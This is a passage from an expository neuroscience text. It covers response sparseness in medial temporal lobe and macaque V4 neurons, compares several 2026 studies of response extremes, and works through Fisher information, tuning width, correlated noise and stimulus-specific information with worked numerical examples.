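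The true fraction may be lower than the estimate, because electrodes miss many silent neurons and the patients saw mostly people and places they knew. It may be higher if some of the recorded neurons have nothing to do with recognising objects; leaving out half of the unresponsive units raised the estimate to 0.9%. Waydo and colleagues also consider that these neurons may signal that something is familiar or recent. In that case, the relevant set might contain only a few hundred items, and each neuron might respond to just one or a few of them.

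The assumption of a single shared fraction is harder to defend. For a typical session, it predicts that about 16 of 42 units will respond, each to 1.3 pictures on average. In the recordings, an average of only 8 units responded, but between them they responded to 16 pictures, or about two each. We would expect this if a few neurons respond fairly often and most hardly ever do.

*Two-population model for MTL neurons* (Magyar and Collins, 2014) tested this idea on later data from the same brain region. A model in which every cell responds to the same fraction of stimuli fitted very badly. For the hippocampus, a model with two groups fitted well, with 7% of cells responding to 2.6% of stimuli and 93% responding to about 0.1%. If every cell responded to the overall average of 0.275% of stimuli, only about one in 100,000 would respond to five or more of 100 pictures. The two-group model predicts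 about eight in 1,000.

The responsive cells can also be a misleading sample. On these figures, the 7% group would supply about two fifths of the cells that respond to at least one of 100 pictures, and more than nine tenths of those that respond to at least two. If a person knows 10,000 to 30,000 objects, each cell in the 7% group would respond to 260 to 780 of them, and each of the other cells to 10 to 30. Few cells would respond to 50 to 150, the range implied by assuming that all cells respond to the same fraction of objects. The division into two groups is a simplification, and it fitted the other parts of the medial temporal lobe less well.

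Magyar and Collins also object to the Treves-Rolls measure, a, for neurons like these. A neuron might fire at 40 spikes per second to one of 100 pictures, and at rates spread evenly between 0 and 4 to the rest. Only 1% of the pictures would evoke a strong response, yet a would be about 0.27, almost entirely because of the weak responses. Waydo and colleagues describe their neurons as much sparser than those in one region of macaque temporal cortex, where an earlier study had reported a sparseness of about 33%. Part of that gap probably comes from comparing a count of strong responses with a measure that includes weak ones. However, according to *Invariant visual object recognition*, neurons in the macaque temporal lobe respond to their effective stimuli with a graded range of firing rates, and counting only whether a response exceeds a threshold discards those gradations.

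### Responses spread in both directions in V4

Most image classifiers pass each unit's activation through a rectifier, or ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. A unit with a high threshold outputs zero for most images and large values for a few. In *A tale of two tails*, Gondur and colleagues report that most neurons in macaque V4 do not have similar one-tailed distributions, although they had expected them to.

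The researchers implanted 96 electrodes in V4 in each of two monkeys. In each session the animals saw about 1,000 different photographs for 100 milliseconds each, separated by 100 milliseconds of grey screen. The median skewness of the response distributions was 0.87 across 219 neurons, compared with 2.06 for units in a middle layer of ResNet-50. For V1 and IT, they used recordings that other laboratories had published.

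| Median skewness | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaque visual cortex | 1.17 (V1) | 0.87 (V4) | 0.69 (IT) |
| ResNet-50, after the rectifier | 0.99 | 2.06 | 4.43 |

The network's distributions become much more lopsided with depth, unlike the brain's. It is less clear how far this holds for other networks. In the layers chosen for comparison with V4, the medians were 2.02 for AlexNet, 1.34 for VGG-19, 0.94 for Xception and 0.44 for NASNetMobile. Xception and NASNetMobile were therefore about as balanced as V4 or more so, even though all five networks use rectifiers. Gondur and colleagues suspect that because NASNetMobile often adds in earlier layers' outputs, its units' activations are usually well above zero, where the rectifier has no effect.

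Some of the recorded "neurons" were probably small clusters of neurons, and pooling makes a response distribution more symmetric. The sum of n independent units with equal variance and skewness has 1/√n times the skewness of each unit. Three neurons with a skewness of 1.5 would therefore have a summed response with a skewness of 0.87, the median in V4. The researchers checked this against another laboratory's V4 recordings, which isolated single neurons more carefully. The median skewness there was 1.38, but it was 0.85 among neurons that fired more than 15 spikes per second. That laboratory showed each image only once, and spike counts from single presentations are skewed even without tuning. Poisson noise alone gives a neuron that averages four spikes per presentation a skewness of 0.5. Pooling may therefore lower the published median somewhat, but it probably does not create the balanced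 distributions.

Gondur and colleagues tested the predictions directly by showing the animals the images at both extremes, which Karantzas, Franke and colleagues had not done in their study of suppression. They built a model of each neuron using recordings from about ten sessions per animal, then screened 500,000 photographs with each model. In the next session, they showed the ten or twelve photographs with the highest predicted responses and as many with the lowest, among about 750 random photographs. For the median neuron, the images chosen to activate it evoked more firing than 98.5% of the random photographs, while those chosen to suppress it evoked more firing than only 5.5%.

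The suppressing images also lowered firing below its level during the grey screen that followed each image, and the activating images raised it above that level, so a grey screen is not the weakest stimulus for these neurons. It lasted only 100 milliseconds, however, and firing during it may include some rebound from the suppression. A longer blank period would give a more reliable baseline.

The models were less reliable at the bottom of the range than at the top. The researchers also synthesised images for each neuron, using gradient ascent to raise the model's predicted response and gradient descent to lower it. At the top, synthetic images and photographs drove the neurons about equally well. At the bottom, photographs suppressed the neurons significantly more than the synthetic images did. A model can therefore yield a good optimal stimulus by synthesis and still mispredict which synthetic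 image suppresses the neuron most.

Even 500,000 photographs may be too few to find a neuron's strongest and weakest responses. In one model neuron, the strongest response rose by about the same amount with every tenfold increase in the number of photographs. A search had to cover a million photographs before the ones that produced the strongest and weakest responses looked like those found in a search of 30 million.

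### Predicting other responses from the extremes

Gondur and colleagues tested whether a neuron's suppressors help to predict its response to an ordinary photograph. They used their 219 model neurons because nobody can record a real neuron's responses to 500,000 images. For each model neuron, they trained a small new network on a limited set of images to reproduce its responses, then tested the network on random photographs it had not seen. They varied which images went into the training set.

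When the training set had fewer than about 5,000 images, an equal mix of the most and least activating photographs gave better predictions than random photographs. Training on only the most activating photographs, or only the least activating, gave worse predictions than training on random ones. Photographs with responses near the median were also a poor training set. Choosing the extremes from a pool of a million photographs instead of 500,000 improved the mix's results further. Synthetic extremes worked badly, probably because they look unlike photographs and much like one another.

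Random photographs gave better results once the training sets were large enough, as one would expect when the test images are random too. Each "extreme" set also held far more information than an optimal stimulus and a suppressor, because it contained thousands of photographs with a response value for each, and the researchers had replaced a tenth of them with random ones. The result shows that images from both ends of the distribution are a good choice when only a few responses can be measured, but it gives no reason to think that one image from each end would be enough.

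Units in ResNet-50 gave a partly different result. After the rectifier, training on only the most activating images gave better predictions than training on random images, which fits the idea that a one-tailed unit is mainly a detector of its preferred feature. But adding the least activating images still improved the predictions considerably. For example, a network trained only on pictures that strongly activate a dog detector may learn fine differences between breeds without learning that cats and aeroplanes do not activate the detector.

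People showed a similar pattern when they predicted the responses of a model V4 neuron. Volunteer scientists first saw 36 of the neuron's most activating images, 36 of its least activating, 18 of each, or none. Then, 100 times per neuron, they saw two photographs, chose the one they thought would activate the neuron more, and learned whether they were right. They did best after seeing 18 of each kind, and about as well after seeing only one kind as after seeing none.

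For ResNet-50 units, the most activating images alone helped people as much as the mixture, and the least activating images alone made their predictions worse. People's average accuracy on the V4 models was 80.5%, though that includes what they learned from the feedback. The game covered only ten model neurons and ten network units. A pilot version with real V4 responses failed because the responses were too noisy for people to predict.

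The researchers also asked whether responding in both directions makes a population of neurons more useful. They trained a network to name the objects in photographs from a standard set of 101 categories, using only the model V4 neurons' responses. One version received the full responses, and another received only the part above a threshold, which kept each neuron's preferred tail and removed the other. The second version needed about 2.5 times as many neurons to match the accuracy of the first.

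Gondur and colleagues conclude that suppressing features effectively double a V4 population's capacity to represent different features. Their test supports a somewhat weaker claim. Cutting off half of any graded response loses information, and doing this to the pre-rectifier responses of ResNet-50 units gave a ratio of 1.6, compared with 2.5 for V4. That difference is better evidence that V4's lower tail is especially useful for recognising objects. The task also used model responses, so it does not measure what the brain gains, and the extra spikes that two-tailed neurons fire would use energy.

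### Comparing the 2026 studies

Four studies from 2026 describe the extremes of neurons' responses to natural images, and their conclusions do not obviously agree. The studies used different animals, recorded firing in different ways, and tested different predictions on the animals.

| Study | Neurons | Recorded signal | Images screened with models | Selected extremes shown to the animal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
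| Karantzas and colleagues | macaque V1 and V4, mouse visual cortex | spikes (macaque) | 1.2 million photographs of equal energy | no |
| Gondur and colleagues | macaque V4 | spikes | 500,000 photographs | yes, both extremes |
| Ding and colleagues | mouse V1 | calcium | 41 million patches of photographs | synthetic activating images only |
| Lad and colleagues | the macaque neurons of Karantzas and colleagues | spikes | 1.2 million photographs | no |

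Karantzas and colleagues argue that neurons in an area draw their exciting and suppressing features from a common set. This is compatible with Gondur and colleagues' finding that a neuron's two extremes are paired as if at random. Suppose an area's neurons respond to features P, Q and R. One neuron prefers P and is suppressed by Q, another prefers P and is suppressed by R, and a third prefers Q and is suppressed by P. All the features come from one set, but you can't tell what suppresses a neuron from the fact that it prefers P.

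The data of Gondur and colleagues are consistent with this. They described each image by 34 visual properties, such as contrast, colour and the size of curves. The images that most and least activated individual neurons differed greatly, but across the population a property was about as likely to appear in the most activating images as in the least activating ones. Some images that suppressed one model neuron came close to being preferred images for another, as Karantzas and colleagues also found. Contrast differed little on average between the most and least activating images, so the suppressing images were not simply high-contrast images that would lower any neuron's response.

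The researchers tested the pairing by asking whether neurons with similar preferred features also have similar suppressing features. The answer was clearly yes for simulated V1 neurons whose worst orientation is always at right angles to their best. In the V4 models, the similarity was little greater than after shuffling the pairs. Replacing the 34 properties with the internal features of CLIP, a network trained on images and captions, gave a similar result. The researchers accept that, with 219 neurons, the test could have missed a weak or complicated relation.

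Random pairing would also explain an odd result from their attempts to predict real V4 responses. ResNet-50 activations after the rectifier predicted the neurons better than activations before it, although the rectifier destroys information. Before the rectifier, each unit has a fixed pair of exciting and suppressing features, and few of those pairs are likely to match a V4 neuron's. After the rectifier, a weighted sum can take its exciting feature from one unit and its suppressing feature from another. When the researchers let the model recombine the activations from before the rectifier and then rectify the result, its predictions improved further.

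The contrast with mouse V1 is sharper. Ding and colleagues estimated that only 0.006% of natural patches drive a neuron to 85% of its response to the synthetic optimum, and that 0.17% drive it above 64%. Only 37% of neurons had more than 20 patches above the 85% threshold. Ding and colleagues take this as a sign of extreme sparseness, whereas the two macaque studies found that most neurons have fairly balanced distributions.

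A neuron can respond near its maximum to very few images without having a skewed response distribution. Suppose a neuron's responses to photographs are normally distributed, with a mean of 20 spikes per second and a standard deviation of 5, and its synthetic optimum evokes 50. The skewness is 0, yet only about three photographs in a million would reach 85% of the optimum. Responses at the far end of almost any distribution are rare, so we can't conclude from the mouse figures that most patches leave the neurons silent.

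The result also depends on which maximum the responses are compared with. Synthetic images can drive neurons harder than any photograph in the screened set. If a neuron's best natural patch evokes 80% of the response to its synthetic optimum, then no patch reaches 85%, however evenly the responses are spread. Many more would pass if responses were measured against the best natural patch. Skewness is not measured against a maximum, but it does depend on the choice of images. For V4, Gondur and colleagues obtained a median skewness of 0.87 from their own recordings and 0.41 from another laboratory's. Lad and colleagues counted 343 of 438 V1 neurons as non-sparse, while Karantzas and colleagues counted 315 of 443, although both used a cutoff of 2 and the same recordings.

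Recording methods could also widen the gap. Calcium signals follow strong bursts of spikes better than small changes at low firing rates, so they may hide suppression and make a neuron look sparser. Species differences probably don't explain the whole gap, because Karantzas and colleagues also found non-sparse neurons in mice. The most useful comparison would compute both the skewness and the share of near-maximal images for the same neurons and photographs. Until someone does that, the mouse and macaque results are better treated as measurements of different properties than as a contradiction.

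### Describing both extremes in words

Lad and colleagues tried to describe the two ends of the distribution briefly. They found the 15 most and 15 least activating photographs for each neuron's digital twin, then had a language model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, caption each one in detail. The model then compared the captions and wrote a hypothesis about what activates the neuron and, for non-sparse neurons, what suppresses it. They used captions because such models compare many texts more reliably than many images.

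The hypotheses for V1 were about oriented edges, fineness of detail, and whether a feature was lighter or darker than its surroundings. The method thus recovered familiar properties of V1 without any instruction about them. The hypotheses for V4 were about combinations of form, colour and texture. For example, the hypothesis for one neuron was a prominent, high-contrast, eye-like feature.

To test a hypothesis, the researchers used the image generator Imagen 4.0 to make new pictures from it. They shifted, rotated and resized the pictures to suit the neuron, and the digital twin predicted the response. A neuron passed if the predicted response to its best picture was in the top 5% of its responses to photographs, or in the bottom 5% for a suppressing hypothesis. As a control, they shifted, rotated and resized random photographs in the same way.

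| Share of neurons that passed | Hypothesis | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|
| V4, top 5% | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, bottom 5% | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, top 5% | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, bottom 5% | 56.6% | 23.5% |

In V4, verbal descriptions captured suppressing features as well as activating ones, which supports the evidence that suppressing features are specific. In V1, descriptions of suppressors failed for over 40% of the non-sparse neurons. Several unrelated kinds of image may suppress the same V1 neuron, in which case one description cannot cover them all. Language may also be too coarse to specify an exact orientation or bar width, and image generators may fail to draw one even when the description is exact.

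The 5% threshold is fairly loose, since the top 5% of 1.2 million photographs contains 60,000 images and the hypothesis came from only 15 of them. Fewer V4 neurons passed at a stricter threshold of 1% (84.4% at the top and 78.9% at the bottom), though almost no random photographs did. Some pictures also missed part of a neuron's tuning. For example, those for the eye-like neuron did not fully reflect its tolerance of different background colours.

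The tests involved no animals, and the language model, the image generator and the V4 twin all learned from images that overlap heavily with ImageNet, the collection that supplied the photographs. Their outputs may therefore match on ImageNet-like pictures for reasons that have little to do with the neuron. The random photographs had the same advantage and mostly failed, so shared training cannot explain the whole result. But Lad and colleagues acknowledge that it could inflate the scores, and that the descriptions might not hold for other kinds of image.

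The similarity between neurons' activity correlated with the similarity between their descriptions at 0.36 in V4 and 0.23 in V1. Comparing the images themselves instead of the descriptions gave 0.52 and 0.62, so the descriptions lose much of what distinguishes one neuron from another. This analysis used only the most activating images.

None of these experiments tested whether the descriptions predict responses in the middle of the distribution, where most photographs fall. A picture drawn to match "a glossy, dark sphere with a bright highlight" may drive a neuron strongly, but the description doesn't specify whether a street scene would evoke 15 or 25 spikes per second. Researchers could test this by repeating Gondur and colleagues' guessing game with written descriptions instead of the example images.

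## Why the flanks of a tuning curve separate similar stimuli best

A description of a neuron's tuning predicts its response to a stimulus, but the brain has to do the reverse and infer the stimulus from spikes. A neuron helps distinguish two stimuli only if it responds to them differently, and near the peak of its tuning curve similar stimuli produce almost the same response. With unit A alone, telling a vertical grating from one tilted by 5 degrees takes roughly 170 one-second presentations of each. Between 20 and 25 degrees, A's rate falls from 30 to 23 spikes per second, and about four presentations of each are enough. A unit that prefers vertical is therefore much better at detecting small changes in gratings that are already tilted than at detecting small departures from vertical.

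### Fisher information and the smallest detectable change

Fisher information measures this sensitivity. If P(n | x) is the probability that stimulus x evokes n spikes, then

J(x) = average of [d ln P(n | x)/dx]².

The expression in brackets is the rate at which an observed count becomes more or less likely as the stimulus changes. If the usual counts are about equally likely under neighbouring stimuli, J is small and the count is weak evidence of which stimulus was present.

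For a Poisson neuron that fires at an average rate f(x) for T seconds, ln P equals n ln(Tf) − Tf − ln(n!). Its derivative with respect to x is (n − Tf) f′/f, where f′ is the slope of the tuning curve. The average of (n − Tf)² is the variance of the count, which for Poisson noise is Tf. The result is

J(x) = T f′(x)² / f(x).

At the peak the slope is zero, so J is zero too.

According to Dayan and Abbott's *Theoretical Neuroscience*, the variance of any unbiased estimate of the stimulus is at least 1/J, a limit called the Cramér-Rao bound. They also give the best discriminability for two stimuli a small distance Δx apart as d′ = Δx √J, where d′ is the difference between the average estimates divided by the standard deviation of the estimates. The threshold, or smallest detectable difference, is defined here as the separation at which d′ = 1, which is Δx = 1/√J. At that separation, someone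 given the responses to both gratings would pick the more clockwise one correctly about 76% of the time. Real observers may do worse, since the formula assumes the best possible use of the spikes.

Neuroscientists began to apply this reasoning to populations of tuned neurons in the late 1980s. In 1988 Michael Paradiso compared the Cramér-Rao bound for orientation with the thresholds of human observers, a comparison that Dayan and Abbott reproduce. In *Simple models for reading neuronal population codes* (1993), Seung and Sompolinsky compared simple networks with the best possible decoder. One network computed a population vector, an average of the neurons' preferred directions weighted by their firing. For narrowly tuned neurons it was much less precise than the best decoder, so a brain that read the spikes this way would not use all the information in them.

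### Where on the flank the information is greatest

Suppose the tuning curve is a Gaussian with peak rate M, standard deviation s and no firing far from the peak, so that f(x) = M exp(−x²/2s²), with x measured from the optimum. Its slope is −(x/s²) f(x). Substituting this into the Poisson formula gives

J(x) = T M (x²/s⁴) exp(−x²/2s²).

This is the average spike count multiplied by x²/s⁴. Moving away from the peak makes each spike more informative but reduces the number of spikes. J is largest at x = √2 s, or 1.41 standard deviations from the peak. The threshold there is 1.17 s/√(TM), so it is proportional to the width and inversely proportional to the square root of the spike count at the peak.

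The table applies the formula to unit A, with 0.2 seconds to count spikes.

| Distance from A's optimum | Average spikes in 0.2 s | Change in spikes per degree | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 10.0 | 0 | infinite |
| 5° | 9.7 | 0.12 | 26° |
| 10° | 8.8 | 0.22 | 13° |
| 20° | 6.1 | 0.30 | 8.1° |
| 28° | 3.7 | 0.26 | 7.4° |
| 40° | 1.4 | 0.14 | 8.6° |
| 60° | 0.1 | 0.02 | 20° |

Unit A's best threshold is 7.4 degrees, for gratings about 28 degrees from its optimum, where it fires at little more than a third of its peak rate. Unit B is more broadly tuned, and its best threshold is about 11 degrees, for gratings 42 degrees from its optimum. Unit C has the same orientation curve as A, so it has the same orientation thresholds. But C's response does not depend on phase, so it has no Fisher information about phase.

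A's curve is steepest at 20 degrees, one standard deviation from the peak, but the information is greatest further out because Poisson noise shrinks as the rate falls. Many accounts treat the two points as one. A caption in Dayan and Abbott places the maximum of Fisher information where the slope is highest, but the formula puts it at 1.41 for the neuron shown, which has s = 1 and Poisson noise. The difference is small in practice, since A's threshold is only about 10% worse at the steepest point than at the best one. Teng and Levy (2013), in *Where are the most informative neurons?*, also found that the best position for fine discrimination usually lies further out than the steepest slope. In their simulation of 620 motion-sensitive neurons with an average tuning width of 47 degrees, performance was best about 70 degrees from the peak, close to the 66 degrees given by 1.41 × 47.

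The best position depends on the noise. If the variance is the same for every stimulus, J is proportional to the squared slope and is greatest one standard deviation from the peak. Adding a constant baseline rate also moves the best position closer to the peak, because the noise no longer vanishes in the tail. D's baseline of 5 spikes per second moves its best position in to about 26 degrees and raises its lowest threshold to 8.8 degrees.

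If noise grows faster with the mean response than Poisson noise does, the best point moves farther from the peak. May and Solomon (2015), in *Connecting psychophysical performance to neuronal response properties I*, use a model in which a neuron's gain, a factor that multiplies its firing rate, varies from trial to trial. The response variance then equals the mean plus the squared mean times the variance of the gain. If A's gain had a standard deviation of 0.5 and this variation were not corrected for, the ratio of squared slope to variance would be greatest about 35 degrees from the peak.

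Some tuning curves have only one flank. A sigmoid curve, which rises from zero and levels off, is steepest at half its maximum, but with Poisson noise its Fisher information is greatest where the response is a third of the maximum. On a straight ramp, like those of the face cells that Chang and Tsao studied, the slope is the same everywhere. Such a cell distinguishes neighbouring faces equally well all along its axis if the noise is constant, but with Poisson noise it does so best at the low end, furthest from its "optimal" face.

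### Which units in a population contribute

If neurons' noise is independent, their Fisher information adds up. Take 36 copies of unit A, with preferred orientations spaced every 5 degrees around the full 180. For any grating, the sum is close to

J = √(2π) T M / (s × spacing),

or 0.25 per square degree, which gives a threshold of 2.0 degrees in 0.2 seconds. That is nearly four times finer than the best single unit achieves. Quadrupling the number of units would halve it to 1 degree.

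| Units' preferred orientation, relative to the grating | Number of units | Share of spikes | Share of Fisher information |
|---|---|---|---|
| within 10° | 5 | 47% | 6% |
| 15° to 45° away | 14 | 51% | 81% |
| 50° to 90° away | 17 | 2% | 13% |

The five units that respond most strongly fire almost half the spikes but supply only 6% of the information. Silencing them would raise the threshold from 2.0 to 2.1 degrees, whereas silencing the 14 units in the second row would raise it to 4.6 degrees. Every unit belongs to each group for some gratings, so all of them are useful, but each contributes least to fine distinctions around its own preferred orientation.

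Four neurons in the cricket illustrate this. According to Dayan and Abbott, they encode the direction of light air currents. Each has a tuning curve shaped like a cosine with the negative half cut off, and their preferred directions are 90 degrees apart. In simulations based on the measured means and variances of the responses, the error in the decoded wind direction dips at the four preferred directions. At each of these directions, one neuron is at its peak and its two neighbours are just starting to fire, where their curves are steepest. Dayan and Abbott attribute the dips to the neighbours rather than to the neuron at its peak.

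A floor under the tuning curves is costly for a whole population. May and Solomon derived an approximate factor by which it reduces the total,

Q(y) = 1 + 2y [1 − (1 + y) ln(1 + 1/y)],

where y is the floor divided by the height of the bell above it. For D, y is 5/45 and Q is 0.65, so a floor of 5 spikes per second removes about a third of the information. A population of D units spaced like the A units would have a threshold of about 2.6 degrees. May and Solomon checked their equations against simulated discrimination experiments and found close agreement.

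### Narrow or broad tuning

Narrowly tuned units have steeper flanks, but fewer of them respond to any one stimulus. For orientation alone, narrow tuning still gives a lower threshold. Replacing the A units with B units, whose tuning curves are 50% wider, raises the population's threshold from 2.0 to about 2.5 degrees. This increase is proportionally smaller than for single units, whose best thresholds are 7.4 degrees for A and 11 degrees for B, because more B units respond to each grating.

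Zhang and Sejnowski (1999), in *Neuronal Tuning*, showed that the answer depends on how many properties of the stimulus the neurons encode. If each neuron has tuning of width s along D properties, the number of neurons that respond to a stimulus grows as s^D, while the information each one gives about any single property shrinks as 1/s². The population's information therefore scales as

J ∝ s^(D−2).

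Making every tuning curve 1.5 times as broad cuts the information by a third when D is 1, leaves it unchanged when D is 2, and increases it by half when D is 3. The rule does not depend on the exact shape of the tuning curves or the distribution of spike counts, and it allows some correlation in the noise. Solla (2006), in *How Do Neurons Look at the World?*, concludes that only extremely specialised neurons benefit from narrow tuning.

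That conclusion assumes that the neurons cover the stimulus space evenly, that their density and peak rates do not change with tuning width, and that their tuning is equally wide along every property. Covering the space evenly requires many more neurons as the number of dimensions grows. It takes 36 units to cover one property in 36 steps, but 46,656 to cover three properties equally finely. We therefore can't use the rule to decide whether broad tuning would suit the inferotemporal cortex, where Wang and Ponce infer that neurons are tuned along many dimensions.

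The range of stimuli must also be much larger than the tuning width. Brown and Bäcker (2006), in *Optimal neuronal tuning for finite stimulus spaces*, dropped that assumption and found that narrow tuning improves accuracy for one or two properties, but an intermediate width is best for three or more. If a population needs to encode only one of several properties precisely, *Multidimensional Encoding Strategy of Spiking Neurons* recommends narrow tuning for that property and broad tuning for the others. The narrow tuning gives steep flanks, and the broad tuning keeps many neurons active.

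Very narrow tuning can separate similar stimuli poorly even when only a single property varies, because the curves no longer overlap. Suppose the 36 units had a standard deviation of 1 degree instead of 20. A grating at one unit's preferred orientation would fall on the flat top of that unit's curve, and the next unit, whose peak is 5 degrees away, would almost never fire. The threshold would be 23 degrees, although the formula for the whole population gives about 0.4.

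### Fisher information as a distance between responses

The population's response to a stimulus can also be pictured as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. As the grating turns, the point traces a curve. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, show that if every neuron has independent noise with a variance of 1, then

J(x) = Σ f′ᵢ(x)²,

which is the squared speed of the point along its curve. The squared distance between the responses to two neighbouring stimuli is therefore about J Δx². Poisson noise does not have a constant variance, but taking twice the square root of each spike count brings the variance close to 1. The slope of 2√(Tf) is √T f′/√f, and its square is the Poisson formula again. On this scale, gratings 2 degrees apart evoke responses about one unit of distance apart in the population of A units.

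Very different sets of tuning curves can produce the same distances between responses. Suppose two neurons respond to a grating at orientation θ with 20 + 10 cos 2θ and 20 + 10 sin 2θ, so that the first prefers 0 degrees and the second 45. The distance between their responses to any two gratings is 20 |sin Δθ|, where Δθ is the angle between the gratings. A pair with preferred orientations of 20 and 65 degrees gives the same distances, because its responses trace the same circle with the axes rotated. If the noise is equal and independent across neurons, both pairs separate any two gratings equally well, even though all four neurons have different optimal stimuli. Kriegeskorte and Wei point out that in larger populations, rotating the axes can change the shapes of the tuning curves as well as their positions. The neurons' optimal stimuli therefore can't be inferred from how well the population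 distinguishes stimuli.

The converse also fails, because Fisher information fixes only the distances between responses to neighbouring stimuli. Kriegeskorte and Wei simulated two neurons whose joint response moved along a straight, bent or folded line, always at the same speed, so the Fisher information was identical in all three cases. But the fold brought the responses to very different stimuli close together, which made those stimuli easy to confuse. Azeglio, Laquitaine and colleagues (2026), in *A multi-scale information geometry reveals the structure of mutual information*, show the same problem with one neuron. A bell-shaped tuning curve and a steadily rising one can be equally steep at every stimulus, which gives them the same Fisher information everywhere if the noise is constant. The rising curve still conveys more information about the stimulus, because the bell-shaped curve gives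 the same response to stimuli on either side of its peak.

They propose a measure that includes such large differences. They add random noise to the stimulus, calculate the Fisher information that remains, and add up the results over all amounts of noise. The more noise they add, the coarser the distinctions that remain. For a single stimulus property, half the average of this sum equals the mutual information, the total reduction in uncertainty about the stimulus that the responses provide.

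Azeglio and colleagues also warn against calculating Fisher information from a fitted model such as a digital twin. Natural photographs vary in some ways much more than in others, so a model trained on them can predict responses well and still have the wrong slope for changes that photographs rarely contain. Fisher information depends directly on those slopes, so the directions in which a twin looks most sensitive may be artefacts of the model.

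### Correlated noise

Simply adding up the neurons' information is correct only if their noise is independent. When it is not, researchers often use linear Fisher information, which *Measuring Fisher Information Accurately in Correlated Neural Populations* defines through the precision of the best linear estimate of the stimulus:

J = f′ᵀ Σ⁻¹ f′.

Here f′ lists the slopes of the neurons' average counts, and Σ is the covariance matrix of their noise.

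Correlated noise can lower or raise the joint threshold of two units, depending on where their preferred orientations lie. Two A units that are each at their best distance from a grating have a joint threshold of 5.2 degrees if their noise is independent. If the grating lies on opposite flanks of their curves, turning it makes one unit fire more and the other less. Shared noise moves both in the same direction and partly cancels when a reader compares them, so a correlation of 0.2 lowers the threshold to 4.7 degrees. If both units prefer the same orientation, shared noise has the same effect on them as turning the grating, and the same correlation raises the threshold to 5.7 degrees.

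Correlated noise can even make a unit at its peak useful for fine discrimination. Its response does not change when the grating turns slightly, but it can be used to estimate the noise in another unit's response. If A is 28 degrees from its peak and its noise has a correlation of 0.5 with the noise of a unit at peak, reading both units lowers the threshold from 7.4 to 6.4 degrees. With a correlation of 0.2, the threshold falls only to 7.2 degrees.

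The most harmful noise moves the whole population exactly as a change in the stimulus would. *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* gives a formula for it that goes back to Moreno-Bote and colleagues. If the information without this noise is J₀ and the noise has strength ε, then

J = J₀ / (1 + ε J₀).

J cannot exceed 1/ε, however many neurons there are. Suppose the shared noise resembles a random tilt of the grating with a standard deviation of 1 degree. It raises the threshold of the 36 A units only from 2.0 to 2.2 degrees. With ten times as many units, the threshold would be 0.6 degrees without the shared noise but 1.2 degrees with it, and no number of units can bring it below 1 degree.

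Researchers disagree about whether real brains have such a limit. *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* tested how well recorded activity distinguishes pairs of motion directions and found that correlated noise limits the information for all directions. *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* found that noise in mouse V1 imposes no such limit. Recordings include only a sample of the neurons, so both findings rely on extrapolating to larger populations.

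Correlations also change with experience. A standard way to measure their effect is to shuffle the trials separately for each neuron, which removes shared noise but keeps every tuning curve. *Task learning increases information redundancy of neural responses in macaque visual cortex* (2026) compares real with shuffled responses and reports that neurons' information overlaps more after monkeys learn a discrimination task, a change that the tuning curves alone would not show.

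Other shared noise does little damage. In May and Solomon's model, all neurons share the same fluctuations in gain, which scale the whole response up or down without making one orientation look like another. If the gain has a standard deviation of 0.5, precision falls by a quarter and the A population's threshold rises from 2.0 to 2.3 degrees. For Gaussian tuning curves, a decoder that was not given the gain on each trial performed almost as well as one that was.

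The pattern of noise may also help to distinguish one brain area from another. *Beyond Activation Alignment* (2026) tried to match populations from the same visual area in different mice, using their neurons' responses to gratings. A summary based on Fisher information gave the right match 46% of the time when it included the noise covariance and 22% when it didn't. A standard comparison of the responses themselves gave the right match 29% of the time. For matching different depths within V1, however, the standard comparison did slightly better than the summary with noise covariance, at 48% against 47%.

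### Few spikes and few neurons

The Cramér-Rao bound limits how good an estimate can be, but with little data, it may be that no estimate comes close to that limit. When the grating is 60 degrees from A's optimum, about nine out of ten presentations of 0.2 seconds evoke no spike, yet the formula still gives a threshold of 20 degrees. Even the best threshold, 7.4 degrees, is based on three or four spikes, and A gives the same average count for gratings tilted 28 degrees to the left and to the right. That threshold therefore applies only if the direction of the tilt and its approximate size are already known. In a population, other units can provide that information.

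With many neurons or long counting times, the best estimates approach the bound. How many neurons or how much time this takes depends on the code, so choosing a code by its Fisher information can be misleading. For the units with a standard deviation of 1 degree, a grating midway between two preferred orientations has a nominal threshold of about 0.4 degrees, yet roughly two presentations in five would evoke no spikes from any unit. *Optimal Population Coding, Revisited* compared codes by how well an ideal observer could discriminate or reconstruct stimuli, and found that the best tuning width depends strongly on the time available. Maximizing Fisher information gives the same width whatever the time, and the resulting codes perform very badly when only a few spikes are available.

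In *The influence of population size, noise strength and behavioral task*, Yarrow and Seriès (2015) found that Fisher information correctly predicts which stimuli a neuron encodes best if the population is large or the task is to separate similar stimuli. In small, noisy populations, a measure called stimulus-specific information can instead be highest at the peak of the tuning curve.

The threshold at the peak is infinite because it is calculated for tiny changes only. Turning the grating about 17 degrees from vertical lowers A's average count from 10 to 7, a drop of one standard deviation. A horizontal grating evokes almost no spikes, so a single presentation is nearly always enough to tell it from a vertical one.

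## When the peak is the most informative part

Fisher information measures how well a neuron distinguishes a stimulus from very similar ones. But an animal often has to identify a stimulus from among many, including very different ones. A neuron's strongest responses can then be its most useful, and the stimulus it signals best may be the one at the peak of its tuning curve.

### Specific information and SSI

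A response is informative if it reduces uncertainty about the stimulus. Entropy measures that uncertainty in bits: H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s). Two equally likely stimuli have an entropy of 1 bit, and three have 1.58. The specific information of a response r is the drop in entropy that it brings,

i(r) = H(S) − H(S | r),

where H(S | r) is the entropy that remains after the response. The stimulus-specific information, or SSI, of a stimulus s averages this over the responses that s evokes:

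SSI(s) = Σ p(r | s) i(r).

Suppose a unit sees three equally likely gratings and gives either a high or a low response.

| | Vertical | Oblique | Horizontal | Specific information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a high response | 80% | 20% | 0% | |
| Chance of a low response | 20% | 80% | 100% | |
| Probability of each grating after a high response | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.863 bits |
| Probability of each grating after a low response | 10% | 40% | 50% | 0.224 bits |
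| SSI | 0.735 bits | 0.352 bits | 0.224 bits | |

The SSI of the vertical grating is 0.8 × 0.863 + 0.2 × 0.224 = 0.735 bits. Vertical has the highest SSI because it usually evokes the high response, which leaves little doubt about which grating was shown. The three SSIs average 0.437 bits, which is the mutual information between gratings and responses.

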